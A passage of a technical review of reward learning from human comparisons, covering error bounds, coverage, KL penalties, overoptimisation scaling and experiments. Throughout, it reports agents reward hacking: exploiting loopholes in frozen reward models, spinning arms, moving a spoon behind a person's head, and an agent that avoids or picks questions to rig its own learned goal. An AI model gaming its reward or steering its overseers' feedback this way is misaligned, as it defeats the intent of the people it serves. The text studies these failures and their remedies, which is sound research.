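The positive result offers little reassurance because it requires a very small average error when some steps are rare. If the rarest step makes up a share q of the data and the average error is a, no single step can have an error above a/q, so the loss is at most 2 · H · a/q. To guarantee a loss below 9 points in the example with 10,000 states, the average error would have to be under 0.0000045, about 22 times smaller than the error in that example. With a million states, the limit would be another hundred times smaller.

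The negative result can be shown with any bad policy whose steps make up less than a fraction a of the data. If r-hat predicts the maximum reward of 1 on those steps and is correct everywhere else, its average error is below a, yet no policy has a higher predicted total reward than the bad one. Collecting the data differently does not always help. If a is 0.01 and there are more than 100 bad policies with no steps in common, the steps of at least one must make up less than 1% of the data, however the developers collect it.

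These statements are about what a reward model could do. A particular model with the same average error may make its mistakes in places where training would not lead any policy, and the average alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the data represents the steps that a new policy will take. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) gives a standard definition, the concentrability coefficient:

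C(π) = the largest value, over all steps, of (share of π's steps) / (share of the data)

A coefficient of 1 means that the policy visits each step as often as it appears in the data. A policy that stays in one of the 10,000 states has a coefficient of 10,000, because that state makes up one ten-thousandth of the data.

The coefficient converts an average error on the data into a limit on the error along the policy's path:

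err(π) ≤ H · C(π) · (average error on the data)

For the flawed state, this gives 100 × 10,000 × 0.0001 = 100, which equals the gap between the predicted 100 points and the true 0.

Better data could lower the coefficient for one chosen policy, but not for all policies at once. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces the term coverability for the lowest coefficient that any single data distribution could achieve for every policy. Here it is 10,000, because any distribution over the 10,000 states gives at least one state a share of 1/10,000 or less, and some policy spends all its time in that state.

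When the agent can't collect more data, good coverage of the best policy is essential. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a number of samples proportional to

S · H² · C(π\*) / ε²

is enough to find an ε-optimal policy. If C(π\*) is infinite, because the data misses something the best policy does, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data. Since nobody knows π\* in advance, nobody can calculate C(π\*) exactly from the data either, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

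This result requires the data to cover only the best policy, but an agent that simply maximises r-hat needs data on every policy that looks good, because it might choose any of them. Lee, Kim and colleagues compare this agent with a pessimistic one, which subtracts from each prediction the amount u by which it could be wrong. The pessimistic agent never overrates a policy, and it underrates the best one by at most twice the sum of u along that policy's path. Its loss therefore cannot exceed twice that sum, however badly r-hat predicts rewards elsewhere.

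In the example, suppose the predicted reward could be off by 1 for the flawed state and by 0.05 for the best state. The pessimistic agent compares 1 − 1 = 0 with 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 and chooses the best state. This works only if u is large enough where r-hat is wrong. Estimating u from the disagreement between several networks may give a value near zero for the flawed state, since such networks often make the same mistakes.

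### Coverage of features instead of states

Counting visits state by state is too strict for a reward model that generalises. If a robot enters a room missing from the data, this count makes the coefficient infinite, even though the person may care only about dirt and damage, which appear in the data from many other rooms.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a coefficient that depends on the reward class, and *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) writes out a version of it for language models. For each reward function in the class, it divides

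(error in the predicted difference between a target policy and a reference policy)

by

√(average squared error in the predicted differences on the labelled pairs)

The coefficient is the largest of these ratios, or zero if they are all negative.

Suppose the cleaning robot's r-hat is wrong only about damage, by 0.1 per incident, and that in 1% of the labelled pairs exactly one of the two clips shows an incident. The average squared error over all labelled pairs is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, and its square root is 0.01. If one policy breaks one thing per clip and another breaks nothing, the predicted difference in their reward per clip is off by 0.1. The coefficient is the ratio of these two errors, 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, and it does not depend on the number of rooms in the house.

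If no labelled pair differs in damage, r-hat can predict anything about damage and still have zero error on the data, so the coefficient has no upper limit.

### Fewer labels leave more to guesswork

Having fewer labels affects both parts of the bound, because the estimates for familiar steps become noisier and more types of step have no label.

The 5,500 comparisons of an Atari run contain 11,000 clips. Suppose the game has 10,000 equally common types of situation and each clip shows one of them. If the program picked the clips at random, about 3,300 types would not appear in any clip. With a fifth as many comparisons, about 8,000 would be missing. For the missing types, r-hat has to extrapolate from other situations.

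The agent then looks for the highest predictions. Suppose the extrapolated values are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest overestimate among 3,300 of them would be about 0.36, more than three times the typical error. An agent that can reach any situation may end up in the one with this overestimate.

Structure in the reward reduces this risk, because a correct model with few unknowns leaves little to extrapolate. The algorithms of Kong and Yang and of Wang and colleagues use this structure to limit the largest error on the steps that matter, rather than the average. If their assumptions hold, they would detect a flawed state like the one above.

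Collecting labels throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did, also improves coverage, because the data follows the agent into new situations.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers can also limit how far the agent moves from the behaviour that people judged. In RLHF, the agent usually maximises

predicted total − β · KL(π, reference policy)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For an agent that makes one choice per episode, the solution is to choose each option x with a probability proportional to

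(reference probability of x) · exp(predicted total of x / β)

In the example with 10,000 equally common states, this penalty does not help. The reference policy visits the flawed state as often as the best one, so the penalty is the same for both and the agent still prefers the flawed state.

A better reference policy changes the result. Suppose it chooses the best state half the time and the flawed state once in 10,000 episodes. Suppose also that all the other states are worth 0 and r-hat correctly predicts their value. The table shows what the agent then does.

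| β | Chooses the flawed state | Chooses the best state | Average true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 81% | 19% | 17 |
| 2 | 3% | 97% | 87 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 99.9% | 90 |
| 100 | 0.02% | 71% | 64 |
| Reference policy | 0.01% | 50% | 45 |

A moderate penalty nearly solves the problem, but a weak one leaves the agent performing worse than the reference policy, and a very strong one prevents much of the improvement. The developers cannot use r-hat to choose the right value of β, because it predicts the highest total when β is 0.

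Fluri and colleagues prove that an error-regret mismatch can also occur with such penalties. Even then, a reward model with low average error on the reference policy's behaviour can lead to high regret.

In tasks with many steps, a penalty that compares two policies' actions at each step can also miss a large difference in where the policies end up. Suppose that at each step a new policy has a 1% chance of taking an action that the reference policy avoids, and that this action leads into a trap. The two policies look almost the same at any single step, but after 100 steps the new policy has fallen into the trap with a probability of 63%. Zhu and colleagues show that if two policies' action probabilities differ by at most δ, the share of time they spend in different places by step t is at most about t · δ.

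Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare how often the two policies visit each step instead of how they choose actions. They start from the correlation ρ between r-hat and r on the reference policy's steps, and prove that

(true gain) / σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (predicted gain) / σ-hat − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

The gains are changes in average reward per step relative to the reference policy, and σ and σ-hat are the standard deviations of r and r-hat over the reference policy's steps. χ² is 1 less than the average, over the new policy's steps, of the visit ratio used in the coverage coefficient.

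With the better reference policy from the table, ρ is about 0.9998, so r-hat looks almost perfect on the data. For the policy that stays in the best state, χ² is 1, and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 44 points over 100 steps; the true gain is 45. For the policy that stays in the flawed state, χ² is 9,999, and the formula allows a loss of 45 points, which equals the true loss.

The theorem applies only if the reference policy has some chance of taking every step the new policy takes. Using it exactly also requires knowing ρ, which depends on the unknown true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a comparable guarantee. In a simulation of insulin treatment with a flawed hand-written reward, the reference policy scored about −73,000. Action penalties did not improve on that score, while the best penalty on visits raised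 it to about −48,000. Training on the true reward gave −43,000.

For a language model that writes one answer per prompt, the two types of penalty are equivalent. However, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can still fail if r-hat's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not extremely rare.

Suppose the reward model overrates a reference model's answer by more than t points with probability 1/t². A new policy that gives answers overrated by a million points once in 100,000 episodes could then raise its average predicted reward by 10, with a KL divergence from the reference of only about 0.00016. If these errors become rarer and proportionally larger, the divergence approaches zero and the predicted gain stays the same, even if the answers are no better than before. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t)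 instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10, and a KL penalty would discourage the change.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, and quality has no upper limit, gradually weakening the KL penalty raises the true quality without limit. The scores of two open reward models they tested were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for the text that one of these models overrated most. Producing the text they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

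## What has gone wrong when agents optimised learned rewards, and what helped?

Fluri and colleagues proved that an agent can do badly even when its reward model has a small average error. Researchers can observe this failure and trace its cause in experiments where they know the true reward. The causes differ, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Labels that stop too early

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when the teacher answers every question at the start of training. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score. They played extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots.

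The likely reason is that an untrained Pong agent misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so clips of its play contain many examples of losing a point and few of winning one. Suppose r-hat gives −1 for a missed ball and 0 for everything else. It predicts nearly all the early comparisons correctly, but an agent that never misses already gets the highest possible total, 0, so it has no reason to end the rally.

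The remedy is to keep querying people throughout the run, as Christiano and colleagues did in their main experiments. This need not take more answers, but people have to be available while the agent trains. In Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 Atari experiments, contractors labelled a batch of clips about every six hours, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps between batches with no new human answers to correct r-hat.

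### Loopholes in a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model can train a second agent. For each of their nine games, they took the reward model from the most successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. Each new agent had a complete reward model from its first step, which should have made the task easier. None of the new agents did significantly better than agents trained alongside their reward model, and those in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye did much worse. In these three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score fell.

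Part of the explanation is that a comparison of two 25-step clips reveals little about when in a clip the reward arrived. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents could exploit badly timed rewards in some games. In the corridor example, suppose r-hat gives the 10 points for the step from square 3 to square 4, and −1 for the step onto the dock. The direct route still has a predicted total of 8, so comparisons of whole routes to the dock would not reveal the mistake. But a robot that steps back and forth between squares 3 and 4 until the episode ends has a predicted total of 90 and a true total of −20.

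When labelling continued during training, the agent did not exploit loopholes for long. Once it used a trick often enough for the trick to appear in the clips, the teacher marked those clips as worse, and the next update lowered r-hat for that behaviour. The score still dropped for a while in some runs, especially with noisy labels.

Corrections also slow down as questions become rarer. By the end of a run, the labelling schedule allowed only about five comparisons, or ten clips, per 100,000 steps. If a trick appears in 5% of clips, there is a 40% chance that at least one of those ten shows it.

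Agents trained on a learned reward, with labels throughout training, sometimes scored far lower than the same learning algorithm did with the true reward. They scored 35,000 against 106,000 on Hero, and 500 against 12,400 on Seaquest. On Private Eye, however, the learned reward gave the higher score, 52,000 against 42,500.

These results show that developers can't always reuse one agent's human labels to train another. Training a second agent on the finished reward model (r-hat) would require no new labels, but in three of the nine games the second agent failed without them.

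### How the true reward rises and then falls

The most detailed measurements of this pattern come from language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "overoptimisation" for the point at which further optimisation of r-hat starts to reduce the true reward. Measuring it with people would take too many labels, so the study used a "gold-standard" reward model in their place. This model labelled pairs of answers, a second reward model learned from those labels, and the gold-standard model then scored the results of optimising against the second model.

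The true reward first rises and then falls as the trained model moves away from its starting point, the reference policy. For reinforcement learning, the curve is

true gain = d · (α − β · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. A larger α makes the gain rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β · d.

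A small improvement in the reward model can therefore move the peak a long way. If α is 1 and β is 0.3, the gain peaks at 3.1, at a divergence of about 106. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.25, the peak rises to 5.0 and moves to a divergence of about 400. Gao and colleagues found that α and β change smoothly with the size of the reward model, but they found no equally clean rule for the amount of training data.

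*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a candidate for the missing rule. A model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from those labels. For each of 128 new prompts, the program drew up to 8,192 answers from the reference policy and kept the one that r-hat scored highest. This method is called best-of-N, and a larger N optimises r-hat harder.

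The highest true reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 99% of the variation for the smallest reward model, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. Growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, and the square root fitted clearly better only for the larger reward models.

The accompanying theorem treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Whatever method the developers use, the gain is at most

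σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the KL divergence from the reference policy and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can at best help the agent find the best relevant answer among those 2M. The expected maximum of n normal draws grows only as √(2 · log n).

If p is 1, the limit from the data is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Using 500 times as many comparisons therefore raises the limit by 37%, and doubling the limit for 600 comparisons would take about a trillion. The limit is this strict because it assumes that one answer's reward contains no information about another's. A reward model that generalises across answers can violate that assumption, although the measured growth was also slow.

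Aouad and colleagues added random labelling errors that changed about a third of the labels, and the same formula still fitted well. They did not test human labels or train a policy with reinforcement learning.

The problem also occurs in some newer methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits these methods when the true reward is replaced by the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

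### Stopping early

If the true reward rises and then falls, developers can stop training near the peak. The curve for reinforcement learning shows how much true reward they lose by stopping too early or too late. The percentages below follow from the formula and are the same for any positive α and β.

| KL divergence when training stops | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak's | 85% |
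| Half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Twice | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

Stopping too early therefore loses less than stopping too late by the same factor. The peak is hard to find because r-hat keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall. New human judgments can reveal the fall, but they take more human time. Measuring how often people prefer the new policy to an older one, to within five percentage points, takes about 400 comparisons. At 4 seconds each, every check takes about 27 minutes.

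Aouad and colleagues suggest increasing the KL budget in proportion to log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify only a slightly larger budget. This rule needs no further labels, but nobody knows p for a real task. In their experiments, they chose the best N using the gold-standard scores, which are not available when people are the only source of the true reward.

### Irrelevant cues

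A reward model can also predict people's answers for the wrong reasons. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot arms on 52,326 scripted comparisons per task. The models' inputs contained all the information needed to determine the true reward. The table gives the models' accuracy on new pairs and the agents' success rates, averaged over three runs.

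| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The agents did find policies with high predicted rewards, so poor reinforcement learning does not explain these failures. In the feeding task, the agent trained on r-hat had a total reward of 277 according to r-hat, but its true total was −27. The agent trained on the true reward had a total of 124 according to r-hat and a true total of 129.

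The reward model learned to give higher rewards for a lower signed distance between the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. In nearly all the feeding clips, the spoon approached from the front, where the two distances are the same. Behind the mouth, the signed distance is negative. A spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth, at −10, would therefore get a higher reward than one at the mouth, at 0, so the agent moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

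In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Its joint angles and speeds had no effect on the true reward, but the reward model received them as inputs. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed these inputs, and fell almost steadily as they left more in. Removing inputs takes no extra queries, but the designer has to know in advance which ones matter, and it is hard to remove irrelevant information from the pixels of an Atari game.

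Some reward models with over 99% accuracy on new comparisons still produced bad policies. The accuracy test missed the problem because its pairs came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training pairs. Tien and colleagues recommend comparing a wider range of behaviour and asking further questions during learning. For instance, asking about a spoon behind the head would separate the two distances.

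### Rewards that work for only one agent

A flawed reward model can also go unnoticed because the agent happens to behave well. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a small grid in which the learned reward, r-hat, differed clearly from the true reward, yet agents trained on either earned almost the same return. In a changed grid, an agent following the same r-hat would go to an object that destroys the goal and earn a true return of zero.

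McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this by freezing reward models and training new agents on them, much as Ibarz and colleagues had done. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and scripted comparisons. They varied how long the original agent trained while the reward model learned, from a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new agents per model.

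When the original agents trained for more steps, they ran better but the new agents did worse. Most of the clips from 8 million steps of training showed good running, while those from 1 million covered a wider range of behaviour. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips from the longer training taught r-hat too little about how to get from bad running to good, which a new agent has to do. Labels therefore need to cover poor behaviour too, even though a trained agent no longer produces it.

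Ensembles helped in a second test. The environment had an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earned reward for staying inside. The original agents rarely went outside, so r-hat had little data from there and sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards. With a single reward network, some new agents pursued these false rewards and earned almost nothing. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The ensemble hardly changed the original agents' performance, so testing only those agents would not have revealed the difference.

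Averaging works because separate networks tend to make different accidental errors. If the errors of five networks are independent, the spread of their average is 1/√5, or about 45%, of the spread of one. Averaging needs more computing but no extra human answers. But Driss and colleagues found that networks trained on the same clips often share their errors. According to the title of a paper on language models by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble from their Atari method because choosing clips by the networks' disagreement slowed the updates and worked no better than choosing at random.

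The pessimistic agents described earlier need no extra answers either, but they can lose true reward by avoiding uncertain options that turn out to be good. In the cleaning example, the kitchen was worth 5 and the hall either 2 or 7. A pessimistic robot treats the hall as worth 2 and stays in the kitchen. If the hall is worth 7, the robot loses 2 points per episode until someone answers a question about the hall.

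### Mistakes and advice from people

Human labels add another source of error, which experiments with scripted teachers miss. In the 2017 Atari experiments, human labels often worked only about as well as 40% fewer scripted ones. The difference was 2,200 labels per run, or about two and a half hours of paid work.

Careless mistakes could account for much of this. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors made errors 5% to 10% of the time, and at those rates a yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.71 to 0.53 bits of information instead of a full bit. A 40% loss falls within the corresponding range of 29% to 47%, although the error rates come from different experiments and a network's progress need not be proportional to the number of bits.

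Short clips can also confuse people, and Christiano and colleagues suspected this had happened in Qbert. In the later experiments, a reward model trained on human answers did not capture small differences in Qbert, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but it matched the score closely over 1,000 steps.

Some errors came from contractors' well-meant feedback. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more learned reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. Contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this produced "reward pits", where the agent kept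 repeating the same fruitless behaviour.

More labels average out careless mistakes but reinforce this kind of advice. Contractors gave it even though their instructions were to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. Demonstrations guided exploration more reliably.

Comparisons from a teacher that never errs also leave out the size of a difference in reward, as explained earlier. In Seaquest, the player shoots enemies and rescues divers by bringing them to the surface. The agents never learned to surface, partly because the comparisons didn't convey how much more a rescue is worth than shooting an enemy.

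### Repairing a hand-written reward

Learned rewards are still unstable in more recent work on reinforcement learning. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compared several methods on four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and a small grid in which an agent waters tomatoes. The performance of an updated version of the 2017 method often fluctuated, or even declined, as more answers arrived, because a small change in r-hat could produce a very different policy. Without the true reward, a developer would not know which version of the agent to keep.

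Their own method, PBRR, starts with a flawed reward that a designer has written and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, the agent trains on the corrected reward, and the teacher compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The correction minimises

preference loss + λ1 · (corrections to pairs that the original reward ranks correctly)² + λ2 · (corrections to the preferred behaviour in the other pairs)²

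where λ1 and λ2 set the strength of the two penalties and shrink over time. The penalties discourage changes where the original reward seems right, so the method mostly lowers rewards that are too high.

In the corridor example, suppose the hand-written reward wrongly gives +2 for each bump into the wall. The trained robot bumps into it 19 times, while the reference policy goes to the dock, which the teacher prefers. The λ2 penalty steers the program towards fitting this answer by lowering the reward for bumps rather than raising the reward for the route to the dock. If it lowers the reward for bumps only to 0.4, the next robot bumps into the wall 15 times and then goes to the dock, for a predicted total of 12 and a true total of −9. Another comparison with the reference policy reveals the remaining error.

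After two rounds, PBRR did much better than every other method on three of the tasks and matched the updated 2017 method on traffic control. These results are averages over three runs with simulated answers.

The experiments also show a limit of keeping an agent near a reference policy. This needs no new answers, but the reference policy may be poor. Agents that optimised the hand-written reward under such a constraint did worse than PBRR because the reference policies were too weak to guide them well. A weak policy was still useful for comparison, and PBRR matched or beat the other methods even with a random reference policy.

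Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the repaired rewards by training new agents on them, as McKinney and colleagues recommend, and the rewards worked reliably. Longer training did not hurt performance in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, performance eventually fell, so early stopping still mattered there.

Each PBRR comparison covers two complete episodes, which last 5,760 steps in the insulin task, so a person could not judge it in the few seconds that an Atari clip takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulated answers because they considered expert labels for these tasks prohibitively expensive.

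### Agents that steer what they learn

Labelling during training closes loopholes, but it also lets the agent's actions affect which reward it will learn. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse an agent that knows this and plans accordingly. Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Becoming a banker earns 10 points if that is the child's goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if that is the goal. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can give itself the higher-scoring goal by asking the mother.

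Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. The child's process is riggable because asking the mother always leads to banking and asking the father always leads to medicine.

Even an unriggable process can go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the program will make the swap.

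A stronger condition, uninfluenceability, rules this out. The correct reward must depend only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change:

P(reward | history) = sum over possible environments of P(reward | environment) · P(environment | history)

If the parents always agree, the child's process satisfies this condition, because asking either one merely reveals what both think.

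Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a twelve-square grid, with money one step from the start in one direction and a stethoscope one step in the other. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct. A standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first and gave both goals equal weight if it asked neither. A second, "counterfactual" agent pursued the goal the mother would have named if asked.

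| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Total it expects | True total | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

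In the first row, the standard agent spends four steps on a question whose answer it already knows, even though going straight to the money would be better under either goal. In the second row, it avoids a question because the answer would lower its expected total.

The counterfactual remedy requires designers to decide in advance whose answer counts and what qualifies as asking. It also conflicts with continued labelling, since Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while the agent runs to be riggable. The Atari agents of Christiano and colleagues and of Ibarz and colleagues maximise the current r-hat and have no model of how a person's next answers will change it, so they do not plan to rig the process.
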